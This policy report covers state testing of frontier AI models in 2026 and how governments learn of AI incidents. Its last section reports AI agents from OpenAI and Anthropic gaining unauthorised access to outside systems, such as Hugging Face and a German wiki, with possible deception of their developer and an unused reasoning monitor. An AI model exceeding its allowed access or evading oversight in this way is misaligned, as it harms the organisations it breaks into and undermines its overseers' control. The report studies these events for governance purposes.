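Few organisations employ people who understand both frontier models and the weapons they might help build or the computer networks they might help attack. Institutes that do can offer a company a second opinion it would struggle to buy. In June 2026 OpenAI called for the American centre to be strengthened, according to Gizmodo, and by August it had asked policymakers for more money and support for the centre. This suggests that OpenAI values such opinions, though it may also have preferred a small technical centre to a licensing authority.

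This source of leverage disappears if the experts leave. The administration appointed a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Other staff have also left.

Governments also know about threats and systems that companies cannot see, such as the classified systems in which Mythos found flaws. A developer that wants to know how its model performs against these threats and systems has to let officials test it. But officials may keep the most useful details secret, so the developer cannot be sure how much it will learn.

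A good result from a government tester should also help a company sell its model. A customer such as a bank cannot easily check a developer's claims about safeguards, and it has more reason to trust a public body than the seller. But customers have to hear about the result, so the American centre has had little of this sales benefit to offer companies since it stopped publishing.

### What a company loses by refusing

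Governments are large customers and can make testing a condition of sale. In May 2026 the administration was considering a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test AI models supplied to federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The executive order that followed in June contained no such requirement, but in August companies were pitching safety ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing", according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

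A government's threat not to buy a product is weak when it badly wants that product. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the White House was drafting guidance that spring to help agencies get around a government designation and adopt new Anthropic models.

The British institute relies more on companies' concern for their reputations, because the British government has much less commercial and legal power over American companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. The institute could not fine Anthropic, so bad publicity was the main consequence of refusing. The second refusal did little damage to Anthropic's reputation, because the White House had asked companies to hold their models back.

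A company may also cooperate because it expects the government to make testing compulsory. On 4 May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal government review of new models before release. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans the week before. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said models with serious security implications should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe", as quoted by CSIS.

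The centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the day after the New York Times report. The companies had probably begun negotiating before the report appeared, so the report itself is unlikely to have persuaded them. But Google, at least, knew by then that a voluntary test might be the milder of two options.

The British system was reportedly a template for the review the White House was considering. Under that system, the AI Security Institute can test a model but cannot forbid its release. The Decoder makes the system sound stricter than it is by describing it as one in which several agencies assess whether AI systems meet specific safety standards.

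### The June order

The executive order of 2 June 2026 provided only for voluntary early access, which was milder than a formal review. The length of that access was negotiated. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft allowed up to 90 days before a developer shared the model with other trusted partners, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30. The difference matters most for in-house use. If partners had received Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, a full 90-day window would have opened on 7 January, almost seven weeks before Anthropic's staff began using the model widely, and a 14-day window would have opened on 24 March, four weeks after they began.

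The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities, which it calls "covered frontier models". A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify using a classified set of tests, so officials have to examine a model, or at least learn a good deal about it, before they know whether the order applies. A developer may, but need not, ask them to check a model that is still in development.

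Under the White House order, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the government must protect the company's secrets during testing. But the order states that nobody can use it to sue the government, so a company whose model leaked from a government laboratory would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a signed confidentiality agreement.

The order gave the main design work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department, which runs the testing centre, had only a consulting role, which was missing from the May draft. Some officials thought the order assigned work the centre was already doing to a new group, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. This made it less clear to developers which part of the government they were dealing with.

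### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House announced its finished voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August but withheld the document, the measures it would use in testing and the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the tests assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

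The next day officials went through the proposal in Washington with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Only selected companies would learn the details, according to Fortune (2026). Some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer, because they would not know what they were volunteering for (Semafor, *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

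It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly on purpose. That reason does not apply to the procedure, because the White House could say how long testing lasts, who receives the results and what happens when a model does badly without revealing any questions. Members of Congress currently cannot tell whether a company that says it took part did everything officials asked.

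The Trump administration's review will cover only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). This limit is odd, because testing before release is more useful for open models. OpenAI can withdraw a closed model or strengthen its safeguards after a bad test result, but once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards.

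### How voluntary is voluntary?

The June order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing left agencies' powers under other laws in place. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to issue an export-control directive against Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security notes.

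Before the directive ended, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI agreed to the request, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to a memo quoted in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026).

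OpenAI probably gave in partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, but a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the directive. Both companies' testing agreements also date from 2024, before any president had used export controls against an AI model. Fear of the Commerce Department therefore cannot explain why companies began to cooperate, though it may explain how much they have accepted since.

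*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the June order "voluntary in form" but points to the extensive procedures it creates, including NSA tests and a government-managed review window. That description fits, since a developer can refuse to take part without breaking a rule but may still fear how officials will respond.

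A request backed by unstated threats is in one respect harder on companies than a reporting duty, because a company can't clearly tell when it has done enough. A developer covered by California's SB 53 can look up what it must report and stop once it has filed it.

The Commerce Department's powers could make developers hand over models more quickly but also make them slower to admit problems. Officials know whether a company has handed over a model, so threatening the company can help them get one. They do not know about an alarming test that the company ran privately unless it tells them, and telling them may bring on the restriction it fears.

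### American testers first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Its sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies".

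The security argument has some force, because a model that can find flaws in government systems is dangerous to share, even among allies, before those flaws are fixed. But British banks, hospitals and ministries run much of the same software, and they remain exposed while the Americans work on the flaws. Britain also spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does on its centre, so a delay keeps the model from the better-funded team.

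The administration dropped the request within three weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give the British institute early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The reversal was only partly reassuring for Britain. Neither the request nor its withdrawal required a law, a published order or British consent, so the White House could repeat the request before the next release. The June directive was even harsher because its limits on foreigners' access, as written, covered British government testers.

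Britain could reduce this risk by making testing a legal condition of selling a model there. American developers would then have to choose between the British market and the wishes of their own government. Some might leave the market, at least for a while, and Britain would then lose access to their models as well as the chance to test them.

### Moving closer to the White House

The American centre's problem, by contrast, is its independence. In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

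The Associated Press reported in November, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. This account is consistent with an earlier report by The Information, which cited a White House official. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen. The centre has a tiny budget and no permanent director, so it needs a powerful sponsor, and its findings are of little use if no senior official reads them.

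CAISI, a little like NASA's reporting system for pilots, has had no power to punish, and companies have trusted it with models that have no safeguards. If its staff answer to officials who can help decide whether a company may sell its product, developers may start to treat its testers as regulators. They would probably still deliver models, but their engineers might be less willing to mention what worried them.

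### What reaches the testers

Institutes without legal powers can usually get models to test. The American institute kept its access through a change of president, two changes of name and a renegotiation, and the number of developers providing access rose from two to five. The British institute's access is less secure.

Testing a model reveals little about how its developer uses it in-house. NIST's announcement describes evaluations and research but does not mention regular reports on that use.

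News of problems can also reach officials without going through the institutes. Anthropic had an agreement with the American centre in June, yet senior officials reportedly learned from another company about the way to bypass Anthropic's safeguards. It is unclear whether Anthropic knew earlier. If it did, a testing agreement like the one NIST describes would not clearly have required it to notify anyone.

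The gap is widest for incidents. By October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with the centre for more than two years, but the Super Intelligence Force still had to demand incident reports that month. The agreements may contain confidential terms on incidents, but if so, the task force had not obtained what it wanted through them.

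## Reporting under international bodies that decide by consensus

Whereas a testing institute needs the consent of one developer at a time, an international body that decides by consensus can adopt a reporting rule only if every member government accepts it. Each developer must then usually agree to follow the rule.

### How a veto shapes the rule

A group that decides by consensus can adopt only what its least willing member will accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program". Suppose seven governments are deciding how many facts each developer must report every year. Six would accept 50, but the seventh will accept no more than 10, so they settle on 10.

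The six could sign a stricter agreement without the seventh, but what they would learn depends on where the developers are. Suppose there are ten developers and eight of them are in the seventh country. The weak rule produces ten facts about each of the ten developers, or 100 in total. The strict rule produces 50 facts about each of the two developers outside that country, which is also 100, but none about the eight inside it. Nuclear disarmament has had a similar problem. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined it.

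Wide participation in a consensus scheme is weak evidence that it works. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway.

The argument has exceptions. Some organisations let a reluctant government step aside instead of blocking everyone else. At the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, a member can abstain, and the decision then applies only to the others. A disaster can also change what the least willing government will accept. The Soviet Union publicly admitted the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 two days after it happened, when a Swedish power station had already detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a binding convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents, and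 the Soviet Union signed it.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The main attempt at international reporting on AI began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. By December the seven governments had endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 recommended actions include testing systems before release and working towards sharing information about incidents. The governments then asked the OECD for a way to monitor how companies applied the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). They agreed on a questionnaire at the end of 2024, according to a guide from Japan's communications ministry, and the OECD opened it to companies in February 2025.

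The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections. Companies had to explain how they classify risks, test a system before it leaves development, protect model weights and handle incidents. One question was whether and how the company shares information about incidents with others "as appropriate".

Nearly all of this concerns procedure, so a developer could answer every question truthfully without mentioning any particular incident or test result. An incident also does not trigger a reporting deadline, because companies file once a year.

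Companies also have to leave out anything confidential, because the OECD publishes every answer in full. The framework is therefore a poor way to tell governments what only the developer knows. SB 53 and the EU's code, by contrast, let companies report confidentially.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, companies that build applications and companies that only use AI, and it combines tick-boxes with written answers. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimated that a company would need three or four hours to complete it. The US Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would have taken each company an estimated 300 or more hours a year.

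According to the OECD's guidance for the pilot, officials check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work, but not whether the answers are true. They can privately ask for supporting information, and can remove a company from the official list of participants if its conduct does not match its report. Because they do not verify the answers, they would have to hear about any mismatch from someone else.

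### Who has filed

Twenty-five organisations filed in 2025, and 35 had filed under the new version by 30 November 2026, according to the OECD's register. They include a school in South Korea, the Paris transport operator RATP and several small consultancies. The record of the larger model developers is mixed:

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Filed | Filed |
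| Amazon | Filed | Pledged to file but had not |
| Cohere | Did not file | Filed |
| Mistral AI | Did not file | Pledged to file but had not |
| Meta, xAI | Did not file | Had not filed |

Chinese developers are missing for a different reason. Participation is open only to organisations in countries that belong to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that have adopted its AI principles, and China meets none of these conditions.

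Meta, Mistral and xAI have not filed with the OECD, but they have agreed to some disclosure elsewhere. All three signed the Seoul commitments, and Mistral and xAI also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, which requires far more than the OECD does. Filing takes only a few hours, which cannot be much of an obstacle for companies of this size, so they probably see little to gain from it.

When version 2.0 was launched, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it (OECD, 2026). Six months later only about 20 of them had done so, though more may file before 15 January 2027, the cut-off for the OECD's next analysis. Of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025, nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without filing again. The pilot's rules allow the OECD to delist a company for that.

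France accounts for ten of the 35 new reports and Japan for eight. France held the G7 presidency when the OECD launched version 2.0, and Japan started the Hiroshima process. Encouragement from a host government seems to lead companies from its own country to report, but Mistral, the leading French developer, has not done so.

### What analysts found in the reports

The OECD itself viewed the first 20 reports positively. Larger technology companies had more advanced practices, especially for assessing risks to society as a whole, and few companies outside the largest used watermarks or similar tools to mark AI-generated content, according to the OECD (2025). Several participants said that preparing the report had improved coordination between their technical, legal and executive teams. They strongly opposed ranking the reports because it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from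 taking part, according to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an article on the OECD's website. That worry is fair, but without comparison a company with good practices gains little from describing them.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 reports from the first round and found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described tests but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. Thirteen reports covered the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. The reports also varied in length; Microsoft's was 60 pages and Anthropic's was ten, according to the study's appendix.

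Bogen and colleagues also noticed that the developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail, though they had the staff to give more. Some replied mainly with links to their own system cards and policies. This saves work, but a company can rewrite a linked page at any time, so a reader in 2027 may not be able to tell what it contained in 2025.

Of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped the OECD design the framework, fewer than half filed reports under it.

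Version 2.0 has made it possible to count some practices, though only as companies report them. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) describes 31 reports filed between June and September. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other computers that the agent can reach. This gap is useful for officials to know about because an agent's access to tools and networks largely determines how much damage it can do.

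Companies also choose which risks to mention. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) call the Hiroshima framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They looked for 24 kinds of AI risk in the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample excludes developers that were not publicly traded, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers recommend asking every company about a standard set of risks and which safeguards address each one, so that omissions would at least be visible.

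### Declarations about biology

Governments have filed yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention since 1987. The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. To reduce suspicion, its members agreed to exchange standard forms, which now cover high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. The commitment is political, so a government that files nothing faces no legal penalty.

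Participation has been poor for most of the scheme's history. In 2018, 82 of the 182 members (45%) filed, and in recent years the share has been a little over half. The convention's small support staff publish which members have filed, but each government decides whether the public can read its forms.

The staff do not verify the declarations. The Soviet Union took part in the late 1980s while it was running an enormous secret weapons programme. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia admitted its existence in 1992.

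Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a binding protocol with compulsory declarations and site visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, the talks collapsed. The other governments could have gone ahead without the United States, but a protocol that left out the world's largest biotechnology industry would have been worth much less to them.

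### A day to report an outbreak

The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Health Regulations impose a binding duty to report. WHO's members adopted the current version by consensus in 2005, two years after China had concealed the early spread of SARS. A country must assess a dangerous event against four criteria: whether its health effects are serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the event meets at least two, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

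A government that objects to the regulations can opt out within a set period, but it cannot stop them from binding everyone else. The United States used this right in July 2025 to reject amendments that took effect for most other members that September.

WHO cannot fine anyone, but it can act on information from other sources, such as newspapers, laboratories and other governments. It has estimated that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. When WHO asks a government to verify such a report, the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

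Covid-19 tested both parts of this system. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a public notice from Wuhan's health authorities about cases of pneumonia. It asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received a reply on 3 January, later than the rules allow. China faced no penalty, but WHO could start work without waiting for a formal notification.

Reporting promptly can also harm the party that reports. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A developer that expected a report to lead to export controls on its model would face a similar choice about whether to report promptly.

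Countries must also report every year on how well prepared they are. In recent years, more than nine in ten of the 196 countries covered have filed, far above the rate for biology. But they assess themselves, and submitting a self-assessment is easier than announcing an epidemic.

### Counting nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are the strongest of the three. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A government consents when it joins the treaty and signs an agreement with the agency. After that, it must declare its nuclear material and report changes, and it cannot choose which declared sites inspectors check.

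Inspectors check nuclear material much as auditors check a bank's cash. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find only 82 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA considers roughly enough for a bomb.

The International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards in about 190 countries. This is the clearest exception to the rule that requiring consent leads to weak texts, and two bargains help to explain why so many countries accepted such a strong duty. Countries that accept safeguards can buy nuclear fuel and technology much more easily, because the main suppliers normally refuse to sell to countries that do not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempted the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers from compulsory safeguards. An AI treaty that similarly exempted the countries with the most advanced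 developers would miss most of what governments want to know.

Inspections limited to the nuclear material a country declares do not reveal undeclared activity. Iraq had declared some material, but inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that it had also run a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol that gives it more information and wider access. More than 130 countries have accepted the protocol alongside their main agreement, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

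The IAEA's governing board can also vote when its members disagree. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Under a consensus rule, any one of the three could have prevented the finding. But a vote does not guarantee cooperation. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency within weeks, after Israel and the United States had attacked its nuclear sites.

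### Japan's law without fines

A government can turn an international promise into a domestic duty, as the American states and the EU did with safety frameworks. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which has applied in full since September 2025, takes a much lighter approach. It says that companies must cooperate with the government's AI policies, but it sets no fines and no timetable for reports. The government is to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can then give companies guidance and advice.

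Officials have approached companies about publicly visible problems. In October 2025 the government asked OpenAI to stop its video generator, Sora 2, from infringing the copyright of Japanese anime and games. In January 2026 it asked X to prevent the chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people, and put questions to the company. Both problems were visible online, so the government did not need the companies to reveal them. Neither request was about an unreleased model or an incident inside a developer.

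The Act does not require the government to publish its requests or the replies, so outsiders cannot judge how much it has learned from them. The Hiroshima reports partly show how far Japanese companies will cooperate when there is no penalty for refusing. Nine Japanese companies filed reports in 2025, more than from any other country, and six of them had filed again by the end of November 2026. The three that had not included SoftBank and Preferred Networks, which both develop their own models.

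A Japanese company would probably take an official request more seriously than a developer in California would, because it deals with Japanese ministries constantly. The foreign companies whose models Japan relies on most have a duty to cooperate, but their only incentives to do so are their reputation and their interest in the Japanese market.

### What the Hiroshima framework lacks

Five features help to explain why some of these schemes obtain more than others:

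| | Biological declarations | Health regulations | Nuclear safeguards | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, more so since 2026 |
| Public record of who takes part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the full reports |
| Independent sources | None built in | News, laboratories, other governments | Inspections, samples, satellite images | None built in |
| Benefit tied to taking part | Almost none | Some outside help | Access to fuel and technology | A listing on the OECD's website |
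| Binding law | No | Yes, without fines | Yes | No |

The Hiroshima framework has the two features that burden governments and companies least. It is more open than the biological declarations because anyone can read every report. But publishing participants' names has not brought in Meta or xAI. More than half of governments likewise stayed out of the biological scheme in 2018, although it also published the names of participants.

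Independent sources seem to matter more than fines. The WHO cannot impose fines, but it can learn of an outbreak from a newspaper and then require an answer. AI is starting to have such sources. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents from outside researchers, government testers and companies that AI agents had broken into, as well as from developers. The OECD, which already runs a public monitor of AI incidents, could send developers questions about incidents listed there and publish whether they answered. Its members would have to agree, but it would need no new powers over companies. This would work badly for events that leave no trace outside the developer, which is the main way AI incidents differ from epidemics.

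Governments could also reward filing without waiting for consensus. Bogen and colleagues suggest considering the reports in procurement and funding decisions. Any of the 57 countries that support the Hiroshima process could refuse to buy AI from a company that had not filed. Companies would probably then file, but buyers would have to read the reports to get more than a completed form.

The EU already has binding law. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 of the OECD questionnaire touch on EU requirements, and that 58% of those questions are strongly or partly aligned with them. The aligned questions make up about 46% of the whole questionnaire. A company that has done the work to meet EU requirements can reuse much of it for the OECD, so filing takes less work, but EU officials will learn little from the result. Governments outside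 the EU have more to gain because they do not receive the confidential reports made to the EU.

A common form can make a later law easier to write. Saeri and colleagues cite climate reporting, where companies first disclosed in inconsistent ways, then followed a shared voluntary framework, and now face mandatory standards in some countries. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. The Hiroshima framework could also become mandatory, but its questions would have to change first. If a law made the current questions compulsory, developers could still say nothing about what their models had done.

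## What governments were told about the 2026 AI agent intrusions

In three cases in 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI or Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and independent researchers say OpenAI's agents tried to in a fourth. Governments could have learned of these intrusions through legally required reports, voluntary notices or the victims. They could not have received timely warning through a questionnaire that companies fill in once a year.

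| Intrusion | Discovery | First known notice to a government | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July | Hugging Face alerted authorities before anyone had identified OpenAI's models | Victim's report; later OpenAI's report to the EU | EU AI Office asked for more; California said the case fell below its threshold |
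| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June | OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September | Voluntary notice | Taskforce, rapid review and plans for a law |
| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems, May | Independent researchers published it on 11 September | No formal report to the EU by 18 September | None used | AI Office contacted OpenAI |
| Anthropic's model and three outside organisations, summer | – | Anthropic gave documents to the EU AI Office | Voluntary documents, then a formal EU request | AI Office judged the documents insufficient |

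### Hugging Face

Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems while the company was testing their hacking skills, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the intrusion the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

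A government therefore heard first from the victim, Hugging Face, which had already "alerted the authorities" when OpenAI identified its models as the intruders, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Hugging Face may have had a legal duty to report. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that British and EU data protection law treats a breach of personal data the same way whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. An organisation normally has 72 hours to report such a breach to a regulator. But that duty falls on whoever was responsible for the data, so it would not have required OpenAI to report what its agents did to Hugging Face.

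OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent had internet access it should not have had. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July over related activity on its own systems, but the leaders handling it did not understand what the earlier signs meant. No American or European rule would clearly have required OpenAI to report those signs, since nobody outside the company had yet been harmed.

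California officials said the Hugging Face case did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Similar laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena 2026) reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in July. Since nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, only the reporting ground covering deception could apply.

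Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to finish their task. The test was arguably not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to prove was that the episode demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". They objected that officials often cannot answer such questions without the information a report is meant to provide.

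OpenAI's August account strengthens the case that SB 53 applied. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and said current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", which strongly suggests an increased risk. Whether the agents had deceived their developer would still have been debatable.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier Wiener bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It would not have required proof of deception, but a developer could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

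OpenAI eventually published far more than California would have required. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that OpenAI had not answered in its first statement, including how it detected the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI answered both on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risks, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour.

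In July, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* complained that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible. The August investigation partly addressed that complaint, but OpenAI was not required to allow it, and GovAI says the investigation's limited scope left important questions open.

### What Washington heard

It is unclear what, if anything, OpenAI told US federal agencies about the Hugging Face incident. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described working with outside investigators, a software supplier and Hugging Face, but neither that statement nor its August account mentioned any government. The omission is weak evidence that OpenAI told no federal agency, because OpenAI did report to the EU and neither statement mentions that report.

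There was no federal duty to report such incidents, and CISA's unfinished rule is meant mainly for organisations that are attacked. Hugging Face's alert may have reached a federal agency. If so, the federal government learned of the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own models were involved.

Federal officials had already dealt with OpenAI over the release of GPT-5.6, a version of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the intrusion. They may well have received a private briefing, but no published rule specified when to expect one or what it should contain. In October, three months after Hugging Face's announcement, the White House's task force demanded prompt reports of rogue behaviour.

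### RubyGems and the German wiki

RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A week later, a European Commission spokesman said the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

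Euractiv's headline suggests that OpenAI broke EU rules, which is hard to establish because the AI Act requires companies to report only serious incidents, and if OpenAI's account is correct, nothing serious happened. Euractiv more plausibly suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly, since the incident it did report, Hugging Face, appears to be its most serious. This reading may be lawful, but officials cannot challenge it if they do not know about the events a company left out. The AI Office could ask about RubyGems because outsiders had published their findings.

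Press accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another case. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, and Reuters found that the company's leaders knew weeks before the company said anything publicly. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report the wiki case.

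Both accounts seem to come from the same Commission warning that incident reporting is not just a "tick-box" exercise, so one of them may misidentify the incident the spokesman meant. Euractiv published later and had more time to check, but its account could still be wrong. A public register giving the date and subject of each report would have settled the question without revealing technical details.

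### The AI Office's requests

After the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model's "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Euronews first reported this in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin (2026) summarises it in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

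By 7 September the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

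If the office's request to OpenAI was one of those sent on 24 August, the office sent it more than two weeks before the researchers published their findings on RubyGems. The request would then have been a response to the earlier intrusions, not to OpenAI's failure to report RubyGems.

The requests also let officials gather facts before lawyers settle whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the case probably falls outside the reporting duty because of the Act's testing exemption, while Bastians and Herbosch think it was reportable. A company can answer the questions without conceding that it had to report the incident. If it refuses, it risks a fine and a court ruling on the exemption. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, said the Act is "not enough" to regulate frontier models, particularly on cybersecurity.

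Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that documents and test results can leave out the decisions behind them, such as what a company counts as conclusive evidence and when it stops testing. The Hugging Face case supports this. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but did not run it on the tests that led to the intrusion. The public knows this only because OpenAI disclosed it.

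Martino Lena proposes that companies record such decisions in a public list. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Such a team could have asked about the missing monitoring before the tests began.

### Australia's Medicare portal

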